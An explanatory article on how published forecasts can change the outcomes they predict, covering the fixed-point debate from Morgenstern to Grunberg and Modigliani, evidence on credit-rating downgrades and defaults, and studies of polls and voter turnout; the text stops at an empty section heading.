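# Documented cases where published forecasts changed the outcomes they predicted

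## How can a forecast change what it predicts, and how would anyone know?

Performativity is the effect of a forecast on the outcome it predicts. It occurs because people read forecasts and act on them. For example, a lender who sees a company's credit rating fall may refuse it a loan, and a company that cannot borrow is more likely to default. Forecasts in astronomy do not have this effect. The sociologist Merton (1948) noted in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

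Publishing a forecast can move the outcome towards the forecast, making it self-fulfilling, or away from it, making it self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an everyday example of each. A video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers are drawn to it and it fills up.

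Pollsters, rating agencies, epidemiologists and central banks all publish forecasts that people act on. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied what happens when engineers retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions helped produce.

Whether a forecast changes what it predicts depends more on its publication than on its quality. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which cannot change events because the people involved never see them, from public predictions, which can. A forecast that would have been correct if kept private can therefore be wrong once published.

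### Morgenstern's objection and Merton's bank

Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would fail, because it would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought better statistics would not help. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover. Moriarty will foresee Holmes's plan and wait for him in Dover, so Holmes should get off at an intermediate station. But Moriarty can foresee that too, which makes Dover safe again, and so on without end. A forecaster who corrects a forecast for the public's reaction seems to face the same problem, because the public will also react to the corrected forecast.

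If a story about the Harvard Economic Service is true, working forecasters had the same worry. *Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986) repeats it from the economist James Tobin, who heard it from W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor. In the story, a statistical assistant at the service saw signs of a sharp downturn in its charts in the summer of 1929. Crum could find no cause for one in the state of business, and he feared that a gloomy forecast from so influential a service could itself damage markets, so he kept it out of the published report. Fair and colleagues find only mild support for the story in the data, and the service had already warned subscribers in April and May that a recession looked likely. If the service had published the assistant's forecast and the crash had followed in October, some readers would have praised its foresight, others would have blamed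 it for the crash, and nobody could have shown which of them were right.

While Morgenstern worried about forecasts that fail because people hear them, Merton was interested in false forecasts that come true because people believe them. His example is an invented bank in 1932 that is solvent and well run until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their money, and the queue frightens other depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, and within two days this one has failed. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He added that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof that he was right from the start.

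Merton used the bank as a parable, but his main subject was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they were strikebreakers. Unemployed men whom the unions had shut out then took jobs with employers whose workers were on strike. As evidence that exclusion was the cause, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. He discussed the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote.

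### The reply of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954, and the political scientist Herbert Simon did the same in a separate paper. Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity whose suppliers plan their output around the price they expect, while Simon considered election polls. All three accepted that people react to forecasts, but they argued that a forecaster who knows how people will react can choose a number that allows for it.

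The argument uses a response function R, where R(p) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p. The question is whether R has a fixed point, a forecast p for which R(p) = p, because such a forecast is still correct after people react to it.

If the forecast p and the outcome R(p) are both percentages, the gap g(p) = R(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0, because the outcome cannot be lower than 0, and zero or negative at p = 100, because the outcome cannot be higher than 100. If R is also continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, then g is continuous too. By the intermediate value theorem, g must then equal zero for some p from 0 to 100. At that point R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true after publication. On a graph, any unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to touch the diagonal.

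Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Suppose too that there is a mild bandwagon effect, meaning that some voters move to whoever is ahead:

R(p) = 52 + 0.1(p − 50)

Suppose the result would be 52 if no forecast were published, and each point by which the published figure exceeds 50 adds a tenth of a point to the result. Publishing 52 then produces a result of 52.2, and publishing 52.2 produces 52.22. Each correction is a tenth the size of the last, and the pollster can skip them by solving p = 52 + 0.1(p − 50), which gives the forecast that matches the result it produces, p = 47/0.9, or about 52.22. If some voters favour the underdog, so that the slope is −0.1, publishing 52 produces 51.8, and the self-consistent forecast is 57/1.1, or about 51.82.

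A poll of a thousand people has a sampling margin of about three points either way, so nobody could detect a bandwagon this small by comparing one poll with one result. The lack of landslides in elections doesn't rule it out either. According to the polling company Gallup, its founder George Gallup used to argue that if polls created a gigantic bandwagon, some candidate would eventually get every vote. That argument counts against slopes near 1 or above, but with a slope of 0.1 the effect levels off after adding less than a quarter of a point.

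The example also shows that "self-fulfilling" is ambiguous. The bandwagon makes the forecast "she will win" more likely to be right, but it makes the forecast "52%" slightly wrong. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* reproduces a table by Richard Henshel that separates the two cases. A self-fulfilling tendency improves forecasts of a direction, a ranking or the passing of a threshold. It may make forecasts of an exact figure more or less accurate, because the outcome may overshoot the forecast.

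### What the theorem leaves open

The proof guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. For example, the candidate might still get 52% without a poll, while voters respond far more strongly to a published one. Each point the forecast is above or below 50% now moves the result two points in the same direction, up to a limit of ten points. The response function R is then 52 + 2(p − 50) for forecasts between 45 and 55, a flat 42 below that range and a flat 62 above it. Forecasts of 42, 48 and 62 are all self-consistent. A pollster who publishes 62 will be exactly right, and so will one who publishes 42, but the forecast of 42 makes the candidate lose an election she would have won if no forecast had been published. The logical point holds even if no real electorate responds this strongly. Where there are several fixed points, a perfect record of accuracy does not show that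 a forecaster had no effect on the result, and someone who knew R could choose the winner by choosing which correct forecast to publish.

Continuity is the other assumption that can fail. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay home whenever a poll puts her at 50% or more, so that she gets 48% of the vote after such a poll and 51% after any lower one. No published figure can then be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related failure in models of a whole economy under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist.

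Simon's critics kept raising the point about continuity for decades. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) was subtitled "A refutation". Simon returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). Barrow objected in *In short* (1998), a letter to *Times Higher Education*, that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the general version of the argument above, cannot apply to discrete things like choices.

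The objection is strictly correct, since votes come in whole numbers, but it hardly matters with a large electorate. If raising the published figure by one vote never shifts the result by more than nine votes, the same crossing argument shows that some published figure must be within five votes of the actual result. The objection matters much more when a single person picks between two options. Holmes has only two stations to choose from, so his regress never settles as the pollster's does.

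A more practical difficulty is that a fixed point can exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would have to know every equation of the market and how far suppliers will believe the forecast. A forecast that suppliers half believe has a different fixed point from one that they fully believe.

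Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes the requirement in some situations. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, and people revise their expectations after each mistake, a forecaster who could make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one without knowing how widely people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster's difficulty is getting people to believe it. This is consistent with the geometry of the response function, which hermits tilt downwards and trackers tilt upwards. A continuous falling curve crosses the diagonal exactly once, but a rising one can cross it several times.

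So the 1954 result refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. But proving that a correct prediction exists doesn't provide a way to find it. The theorem also doesn't establish how steep R is for any actual forecast, which only evidence can show.

### Telling influence from foresight

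It is hard to show that a forecast changed an outcome, because good forecasts tend to match outcomes whether or not they influence them. Suppose a rating agency downgrades a company and the company defaults a year later. The downgrade may have scared off lenders, or the agency may have read the accounts correctly and the company would have defaulted anyway. Agencies are supposed to downgrade companies in trouble, so downgrades would come before defaults even if no lender ever read them.

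Self-defeating forecasts are even harder to detect than self-fulfilling ones, because a warning that people heeded looks just like a false alarm. A track record can therefore overstate or understate a forecaster's skill.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a review of the sociological evidence, Biggs (2011) states the test as a counterfactual, asking whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. Biggs adds that the people involved usually get this wrong by assuming that the belief reflected reality from the start. The assumption is understandable, because beliefs often do reflect reality. In terms of the response function, measuring the effect means comparing R at two values of p. Only one of those values occurred, so researchers have to find R at the other value some other way.

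The cleanest way to tell whether a forecast changed an outcome is to assign forecasts at random, because a random forecast can't reflect any knowledge of the outcome. In a series of school experiments, researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these children had unusual potential. Biggs cites a pooled analysis of such studies. Under the most favourable conditions, the chosen pupils scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on IQ tests than the rest, which put 63% of them above the other group's midpoint. The effect is modest, but random assignment makes it hard to explain in any other way.

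*Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (2017) comes closer to economic forecasting. Forty people played 180 rounds of a game in which they inflated a simulated balloon for money. Simple messages that the odds might soon improve or worsen changed how much risk the players took and how much they earned, before the odds had changed. The experiment shows that a forecast can change behaviour. It could not test whether that behaviour then changes what was forecast, because the players could not alter the odds.

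An experiment on a music website deceived users about which songs other people had downloaded. When the researchers inverted the popularity ranking, the least popular songs gained downloads and the most popular ones lost them. Over time, though, the very best songs climbed back. A false forecast can change an outcome, but other influences can then weaken its effect.

Biggs regards experimental results as a lower bound on the effect of belief, because people in experiments suspect a trick. In a typical caffeine study, a third of those who received a placebo, and were told so, believed they had taken caffeine. Biggs has a fair point about subjects' doubts, but experiments can also overstate the effect. The experimenter's message is often the only information a subject has, whereas a voter who sees a poll has had months of news. Randomising who sees a forecast also misses any effect that comes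 through other people, such as donors who abandon a candidate after a bad poll. And researchers cannot randomly assign recession forecasts to countries.

For events on that scale, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which a rule change, an error or an accident alters the forecast for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a rating agency might revise its scale and so move some companies up or down although their finances haven't changed. Fraud can serve a similar purpose, because everyone knows afterwards that the promise had no basis. Charles Ponzi told investors in Boston in 1920 that he could pay 50% in 45 days by trading postal coupons, a trade he never attempted. In January his agent had signed up seventeen people, and in July about twenty thousand invested. The scheme had no earnings, so the early investors' profits can only have come from the money of later investors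 who believed the promise.

The main advantage of such studies over laboratory experiments is that they involve real decisions and real money. They depend on the accident being unrelated to the outcome, which is often open to argument. In the 1920s some American states insured bank deposits and others did not, and one estimate is that insurance halved the number of banks that suspended withdrawals because of runs. But states chose their own laws, so those that insured deposits may have differed from their neighbours in other ways. The results also apply only to the cases that the accident affected. For example, the effects of an agency's error about a few mid-sized companies are weak evidence of what happens when a government is downgraded.

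When neither a lottery nor an accident determines who receives which forecast, researchers compare cases that looked alike beforehand but received different forecasts, or they adjust for the differences statistically. One set of studies in Michigan schools related teachers' expectations to pupils' later results in mathematics, after adjusting for earlier results and many other factors. The average effect was again modest. It was much larger for African American pupils, for whom moving from the lowest expectation to the highest predicted a rise in grade from C to B+. Researchers could also use these data to learn how often teachers' expectations are wrong in ordinary life, which they cannot learn from experiments. The expectations mostly matched pupils' previous performance, so they had less opportunity to be self-fulfilling than the size of the effect might suggest.

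Matching is unreliable when the forecaster knew something that the researcher did not record. A teacher may notice that a child has started to work harder, and a rating analyst may have spoken to the company's managers. The researcher then attributes to the forecast an effect caused by what the forecaster already knew about. This bias is serious for published forecasts, because good forecasters rely on knowing things that are missing from the standard data.

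Economic historians have applied statistical controls of this kind to bank runs, Merton's own example. They tested whether a bank's earlier finances and the economic shocks of the time could predict its failure. Self-fulfilling panic was a plausible explanation for the failures these factors could not predict. One study of the panic of 1893 could not distinguish banks that closed temporarily from those that never closed, so runs do seem to have hit sound banks. But the banks that failed outright in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Biggs concludes that there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Large depositors knew more about a bank's condition than the people queuing outside, and a sound bank could usually survive the rumour as long as the large depositors kept their money in.

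## Do credit downgrades help to cause defaults?

Companies can suffer something like a bank run too. When a bond or loan falls due, they usually borrow again to repay it, so they need lenders to keep lending. Many lenders check a company's credit rating first. A rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to default, expressed as a letter grade. Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and the C grades to D, for default. Plus and minus signs divide most of these grades into smaller steps called notches. Grades of BBB− and above are "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade".

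Researchers have good evidence that rating changes affect what borrowers pay and how much they borrow, even when the borrowers' finances haven't changed. The evidence that downgrades then push companies into default is much weaker.

### How a downgrade reaches the borrower

The most obvious way a downgrade could contribute to default is by making borrowing more expensive, and the increase is steeper towards the bottom of the rating scale. *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating Announcements?* (Carvalho, Laux and Pereira, 2014) estimates that in a fairly calm market a B+ company pays about six percentage points above the risk-free rate, almost twice the spread for a BBB− company. Riskier companies would pay more even without ratings, but the rating itself also appears to affect yields. When Moody's split its grades more finely in April 1982, so that a company rated A became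 an A1, A2 or A3 overnight, bond yields moved in the direction the new label implied.

Downgrades also affect companies through regulation. Many banks, insurers and pension funds may not hold speculative-grade debt, or must set aside more capital if they do. When a company's rating falls below BBB−, some of its lenders therefore have to sell its debt, whatever they think of its prospects. The classification itself can affect bond prices. In 2005, Lehman Brothers changed its rule for classifying bonds on which the agencies disagreed, and some bonds moved from speculative to investment grade in its indices. Their prices rose, although no agency had changed its rating.

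Contract terms can also depend directly on a credit rating. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms reported such clauses, known as rating triggers. A mild version is the pricing grid, which ties a loan's interest rate to the borrower's rating. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) reproduces the grid from a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005. Disney would pay 11.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over the benchmark rate if it was rated AA− or better, and 30 if it was rated BBB− or worse. With the credit line fully drawn, falling from the top of the grid to the bottom would have cost Disney about $4.2 million a year, too little to threaten a company of its size.

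Severe rating triggers let lenders demand immediate repayment after a downgrade. When General American Life Insurance was downgraded in 1999, holders of its short-term debt exercised their right to be repaid within seven days, and the company defaulted. Rating triggers also forced Enron to repay debt early when it collapsed in 2001. But Enron had been hiding debts for years, so the triggers probably affected the speed of its collapse more than the outcome.

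### Two ratings that would both prove right

Suppose a company owes 100 and earns 8 a year. Lenders charge it 6% interest if a rating agency rates it high and 9% if the agency rates it low. With the high rating, it owes 6 a year in interest and can pay. With the low rating, it owes 9, cannot pay, and defaults. Either rating would prove right, so both are fixed points, and the agency's record would look equally good whichever it chose. The same is true of any company with this debt that earns at least 6 but less than 9. A company that earns 9 or more survives either rating, and one that earns less than 6 defaults under both.

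If the example has more grades, a small piece of bad news can also lower a company's rating by several notches. Suppose there are four grades, and lenders charge 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% for grades 1 to 4. The agency gives grade 1 to a company with at least 2 left after interest, grade 2 if it has at least 1 left, grade 3 if it can just pay, and grade 4 if it cannot.

| Current grade | Interest | Left over if it earns 8 | Grade it then deserves | Left over if it earns 7.9 | Grade it then deserves |
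|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 | −0.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | −1 | 4 | −1.1 | 4 |

While the company earns 8, all four grades are accurate. If earnings slip to 7.9, a company with grade 1 deserves grade 2. The downgrade raises its interest to 7, and it now deserves grade 3. Another downgrade raises its interest to 8, which it cannot pay. A fall in earnings of just over 1% takes it from the best grade to default. If its interest had stayed at 6, it would have lost only one grade.

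Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, worked out a fuller version. In the model a company's cash flow rises and falls at random, and its shareholders go on paying interest until cash flow drops so low that they do better by walking away. The agency chooses the levels of cash flow, H, at which the company moves from one grade to the next. It cares only about accuracy, so at each boundary the chance of default within a set number of years, T, must equal the figure G that defines the boundary:

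P(default within T years, given cash flow Hᵢ) = Gᵢ

The agency's and the shareholders' choices reinforce each other. If the agency raises its boundaries, the company gets a low grade at levels of cash flow that used to earn a high one. The company then pays more interest, and its shareholders let it default sooner. That makes default more likely at every level of cash flow, so the agency has to raise its boundaries to stay accurate.

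Manso finds the accurate policies by starting with the most lenient boundaries possible, calculating when shareholders would default, adjusting the boundaries to match, and repeating until nothing changes. The result is what Manso calls the soft equilibrium. Starting from the harshest boundaries leads to the tough equilibrium. If the two equilibria are the same, there is only one accurate policy. The proof requires only that each side always responds to toughness by becoming tougher, while the 1954 argument requires smooth reactions.

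Ratings are equally accurate in the soft and tough equilibria, but the company defaults earlier in the tough one. In Manso's numerical example, bankruptcy destroys a fifth of a company's value. The expected loss from bankruptcy is about 10% of the company's value in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one. As in the table, a small shock can remove the soft equilibrium, and the rating then falls several notches at once, which S&P has called a "credit-cliff dynamic".

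The example does not show how often real companies are in this position. Manso finds that there is always exactly one equilibrium if cash flow follows a standard random walk in percentage terms, with no tendency to return to an average. The multiple equilibria appear when cash flow does tend to return to an average, and the interest terms in the example are harsh. The company's cash flow averages 1, and its after-tax interest is 0.75 with a high rating and 1.3 with a low one. A downgrade raises its interest bill by 73%, to more than it earns in a typical year. Disney's grid is much less steep. The danger is probably greatest for heavily indebted companies that must refinance soon, or whose lenders can demand immediate repayment.

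Rating agencies have struggled with this circularity. A few days after Enron's collapse, S&P explained why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It partly withdrew this position in 2004. Moody's, by contrast, began testing in 2002 whether companies could survive if their triggers went off. Manso objects that a company can fail such a test and still deserve its high rating. The company that earns 8 would fail because it could not pay 9%, but it never has to while its rating stays high.

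An agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the soft equilibrium, because its ratings are accurate in either one. Manso proposes that the company pay the agency a small fee for as long as the company survives, which would lead the agency to choose the softer policy. Competition between agencies may not help. If a loan contract uses the lower of two agencies' ratings, one agency that becomes tougher can push the company towards default and make its more lenient rival's ratings inaccurate. Contracts that use the higher rating have the opposite effect. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the higher rating, 20 the lower and 8 an average.

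### Measuring the effect on defaults

Moody's acknowledged in 2002 that its ratings "can potentially become self-fulfilling forecasts". Carvalho and colleagues tried to measure how much a downgrade adds to the risk of default. They collected ratings from the three agencies for 1990 to 2011 and matched them with the accounts, share prices and defaults of 11,215 American non-financial companies, 1,416 of which defaulted. They looked at companies that had fallen from investment grade to speculative grade in the previous three years, and at companies that were already speculative grade and had fallen to B+ or lower.

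The researchers used three methods. First, they added the downgrade to an ordinary statistical model that predicts default from a company's size, debt, profits, cash and share-price volatility. Second, they matched each downgraded company with one that had looked equally likely to suffer such a downgrade but had not suffered one. Third, they used the Heckman method, which models the downgrade and the default together to allow for unrecorded influences on both.

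| Method | Fall below investment grade | Fall to B+ or lower within speculative grade |
|---|---|---|
| Default prediction model | 3.59 | 16.59 |
| Matching | 3.06 | 12.13 |
| Heckman | no usable estimate | 13.35 |

These are increases in the probability of default within a year, in percentage points. Carvalho and colleagues write "3%" in their abstract, which could mean a relative rise, but the underlying estimate is a difference of 0.0306 between two probabilities. That effect would be very large, since only 1.29% of the companies in the sample defaulted in an average year.

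An effect of 3 percentage points a year may be too large to believe. About 11% of the downgrades below investment grade in the sample were followed by a default within three years, or a little under 4% a year. If the downgrade caused 3 of those points, most of the companies that defaulted would have survived with their old rating. The agencies would then be poor judges of risk at the investment-grade boundary, where they are supposed to be useful.

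The most likely source of error, which Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge, is that an agency may already know from private information that default is almost unavoidable. They hope that using three methods reduces this problem, but all three rely on the same public data, so the agreement between their results does little to rule it out. Only the Heckman method is designed to account for unrecorded influences, and it failed at the investment-grade line.

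The matching has other weaknesses. It uses three-year averages of accounting figures, which can hide a recent collapse in profits that the agency was reacting to. It also omits share price volatility, the strongest predictor of default in the paper's first model. Nearly nine in ten of the yearly observations come from unrated companies, so a downgraded company may be matched with one that had no rating to downgrade. In the abstract of a version for another conference that year, Carvalho and colleagues wrote only that such downgrades "may cause" the increase.

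### When only the label changes

A change in Moody's rating scales created a natural experiment that avoids the problem of private information. Moody's had long rated American municipal bonds, which are issued by cities, counties and school districts, on a separate scale that measured how likely a borrower was to need a rescue from a higher level of government. Its global scale, used for companies and countries, measured expected losses. In April and May 2010 Moody's moved the municipal ratings onto the global scale. Ratings on more than $2.2 trillion of bonds rose by zero to three notches, and Moody's stated that the new ratings did not reflect any change in the borrowers' credit quality.

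Some municipalities' ratings moved up, while others, whose old grades already fitted the global scale, stayed the same. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in a draft of *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, compared the two groups before and after the change. The first group's Moody's ratings rose by about half a notch more than the second's. As a placebo test, they also compared S&P's ratings of the same bonds, since S&P had only one scale and no reason to recalibrate. If the upgraded municipalities had been getting safer, S&P should have raised their ratings too, but there was no significant difference between the groups.

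Compared with the other group, the upgraded municipalities issued about 22% more debt in the three years after the change than in the three years before, at yields about 40 basis points lower. That is a substantial discount, since the average yield in the sample was 2.8%. In the year of the change, local government employment grew about 6% more in the upgraded places, and private employment about 3% more. The private jobs were mainly in health, education, shops and restaurants, which depend on local spending. Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths in the previous two years.

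Those are big effects for half a notch, and the job figures come from the draft. In the published version, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) instead report that each extra dollar of local government spending raised local income by $1.90 and that each job cost $20,000 a year. The upgrades may have had political effects too. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2022) found in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?* that municipal upgrades raised the vote shares of the parties in power.

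This is the cleanest evidence that a rating can change a borrower's circumstances even when the facts behind the rating haven't changed. It doesn't show that higher ratings prevent defaults. The upgraded municipalities could borrow more cheaply, which makes debt easier to carry, but they also borrowed more, so their risk of default could have risen or fallen.

*Are investors fixated on credit ratings?*, a 2021 paper in *Finance Research Letters*, disputes what the market reaction means. Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and published the conversion formula before applying it, so an attentive investor could have worked out most bonds' new grades in advance and learned little on the day. If prices moved anyway, investors may have been fixated on the letter grades. An earlier study of the same event attributed the reaction to better information and lower regulatory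 costs. The explanation makes little difference to the borrower, since a fixated investor still lends at the lower rate. But it affects how long the influence would last, because investors could learn to ignore the label, while an insurer whose capital requirement depends on the rating would still have to respond to it.

The Moody's change only raised ratings. For downgrades, the best natural experiment comes from the sovereign ceiling, the agencies' practice of seldom rating a company above its home country. When an agency downgrades a country, companies rated at or above the country's level tend to be downgraded too, while companies just below it often aren't. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) compared the two groups. The companies at the ceiling had been stronger, so if the damage came only from the country's economic troubles, they should have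 coped at least as well as the others.

Companies at the ceiling cut their investment from 26.6% of capital to 17.7% in the year of the downgrade, while similar companies below the ceiling cut theirs by 2.6 percentage points. According to Gillum's (2017) digest of the study, yields on their bonds rose by 34 basis points more than those of the other companies within three months, and by 61 more within six. The two groups behaved alike when a government was in fiscal trouble but kept its rating, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because companies at the ceiling were more exposed to the state. Although the study covers 80 countries from 1990 to 2013, it includes only 73 companies at the ceiling, and it measures investment and borrowing, not defaults. Adelino and Ferreira (2014) used the same design for banks and found that those at the ceiling cut their lending and raised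 their loan prices more than similar banks below it.

Evidence about countries' own ratings is weaker. Schumacher (2014), in *On the self-fulfilling prophecy of changes in sovereign ratings*, found that ratings and economic conditions in Europe influenced each other between 1996 and 2013, so that rating changes could exaggerate booms and busts. The method infers influence from which of the two changed first. But an agency that foresees a recession will also lower its rating before the recession begins, so this method, unlike the ceiling, cannot separate influence from foresight.

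None of these studies shows what lenders were thinking. *Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2023) examined this in a laboratory experiment. Participants decided whether to lend to a computerised company that might default if too few of them lent. Everyone received a private, imprecise signal of the company's finances, and in one version of the experiment they also saw a public rating. Participants lent more when the rating was good and less when it was bad. The ratings mainly changed what people expected the other lenders to do, and did not reliably give them a more accurate idea of the company's finances.

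Merton's depositors were in the same position, since each had reason to join the queue once the others had. The results also suggest that a rating can still attract money when everyone knows it is a little generous. In the experiment this was mostly beneficial, because better-funded companies chose safer projects. But the experimenters had built that reward into the game, so the direction of the belief effect is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the benefit is.

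### Agencies that hold back

Agencies know that a downgrade can hurt the borrower, who also pays them for the rating. Herpfer and Maturana tested whether this affects the agencies' decisions, using loans with pricing grids like Disney's. A grid often sets one price for several rating notches. For Disney, a fall from A+ to A would have cost nothing, while a fall from A to A− would have cost up to $225,000 a year. A company can therefore face a costly downgrade at one time and a free one at another under the same contract, which it signed before either.

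The agencies were less likely to downgrade a client, and slower to do so, when the downgrade would cost the client more. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost lowered the quarterly chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points, to 26% below the average. The pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. In a separate test, Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that it weakened after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities.

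Herpfer and Maturana think agencies are reluctant to downgrade because they are catering to customers. An agency might instead hold back for fear of causing a default, which is more or less what Manso recommends, but concern for the borrower doesn't explain why the reluctance was stronger when the client was more profitable for the agency. The reluctance also appeared at every rating level, whereas the harm from losing access to credit should be greatest just above the investment-grade line. Within each grade, the companies with the most to lose from a downgrade were closer to default on a standard measure of credit risk. Manso's fee was meant to break ties between accurate ratings, but the fees agencies actually collect seem to have made ratings less accurate.

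Investors may then lend too cheaply to companies that are riskier than their ratings indicate. Acharya, Banerjee and colleagues (*Exorbitant Privilege?*, 2021) found that risky companies just above the investment-grade line borrowed at rates that were low for their risk, and traced this to inflated ratings.

Agencies' reluctance to downgrade also makes self-fulfilling defaults harder to identify. If an agency puts off a costly downgrade until the company's condition leaves it no choice, the company will be in worse shape than others with the same new grade, and more likely to default whatever its lenders do next. A comparison like that of Carvalho and colleagues would count some of those defaults as effects of the downgrade.

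## Do polls and election forecasts change who votes and who wins?

Election polls reach far more people than credit ratings do, but one voter almost never decides an election, while a single big lender can ruin a company. A poll can therefore change a result only if it influences many people in the same direction.

Polls and forecasts might change an election's result through turnout, because people who think the result is settled may stay at home. They might also affect which candidate people choose. Voters may back whoever is ahead (the bandwagon effect), rally to the side that is behind (the underdog effect), or vote tactically, abandoning a preferred candidate who cannot win for the better of the two who can.

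Bandwagon voting helps a forecast of the winner come true, and underdog voting works against it. Lower turnout can do either. The lead shrinks if the leader's supporters become complacent and stay at home, but it grows if the other side's supporters stay at home because they are discouraged. If both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, the same candidate still wins.

Knowing the result in advance seems to reduce turnout, and in experiments, polls can win the leader some extra votes. The evidence that a forecast has ever changed the winner of a national election is much weaker.

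### What a forecast does to the value of a vote

Political scientists often describe the decision to vote with a formula that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968. A person votes if

P × B + D − C > 0

P is a voter's estimate of the chance that her vote will decide the election, and B is what she would gain if her side won. D is the satisfaction of doing her civic duty, and C is the time and trouble of voting. A forecast affects only P, which falls if the forecast makes one side look certain to win.

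In a national election, P is so small that it is hard to see why a change in it would matter. Suppose 10 million people vote, and each has a one in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote in a close race. For a voter who values her side's victory at $1,000, P × B is a hundredth of a cent. A landslide forecast can reduce that by a hundredth of a cent at most, which should not keep her at home.

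The calculation changes if a voter also cares about other people. If she thinks the better government would be worth $50 to each of 10 million citizens, the total benefit, B, is $500 million. If the chance that her vote decides the election, P, is 1 in 10 million, then P × B is $50. The size of the electorate cancels out, because a larger one makes a deciding vote less likely but increases the number of people who benefit. A forecast of a landslide could remove most of the $50 by lowering her estimate of P. Or people may never calculate P, and instead go by a rough sense of whether the race is still open.

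Close races have higher turnout, but that doesn't show that forecasts affect turnout, because campaigns also spend more on close races and people talk about them more. Researchers need a natural experiment to isolate the effect of a forecast.

### Voting after the result is known

Until 2005, French citizens in Polynesia, the Caribbean and Guiana could still vote in presidential elections after French television had announced the result. The announcement comes at 8 p.m. on Sunday, when it is about nine in the morning in Polynesia. It is based on exit polls and early counts and is usually accurate to within a point. The territories west of the mainland have about 1.5% of the electorate, so their votes could hardly ever change the result. Since 2005 they have voted on Saturday, before the result is known.

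Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared these western territories with eastern ones, such as New Caledonia, which had always voted before the mainland result came out. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 55% to 64% in the east and from 46% to 65% in the west. From this difference, they estimate that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Other versions of the calculation give estimates from 6 to 18 points.

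A placebo test used parliamentary elections, in which each territory elects its own members and the mainland result does not decide who wins there. Turnout in the west did not rise significantly more than in the east. This is reassuring, but the test is not very precise, since one version gives a difference of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 5.

The French case is good evidence that people are less willing to vote when their vote cannot matter. But it is extreme, because the voters already knew who had won. An ordinary forecast, such as one giving a candidate an 80% chance, leaves people some reason to vote, so its effect should be smaller.

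American voters in the western states have also sometimes heard who won the presidency before their polls closed. In 1980, NBC declared Ronald Reagan the winner at 8:15 p.m. eastern time, and Jimmy Carter conceded while western polls were still open. Studies disagree about whether the early news affected western turnout that year, and studies of the 1964 election found barely any effect. American ballots also include contests for Congress and local offices, so Californians who know the next president's name still have something to decide, whereas a French presidential ballot has only one contest.

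French media are not allowed to publish exit polls until mainland voting ends, but Belgian and Swiss websites publish them earlier. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compares turnout at different hours of the day in the second round between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen. Turnout fell by 3 to 4 points after the foreign polls appeared, and shortly after their release the fall was larger near the Belgian border. However, turnout had followed similar trends in earlier elections, so the polls may explain only part of the fall. Neither candidate clearly benefited. The data are compatible with an underdog effect that cut Macron's margin by about one point, which would not have changed the result because he won by more than thirty.

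### Changing sides

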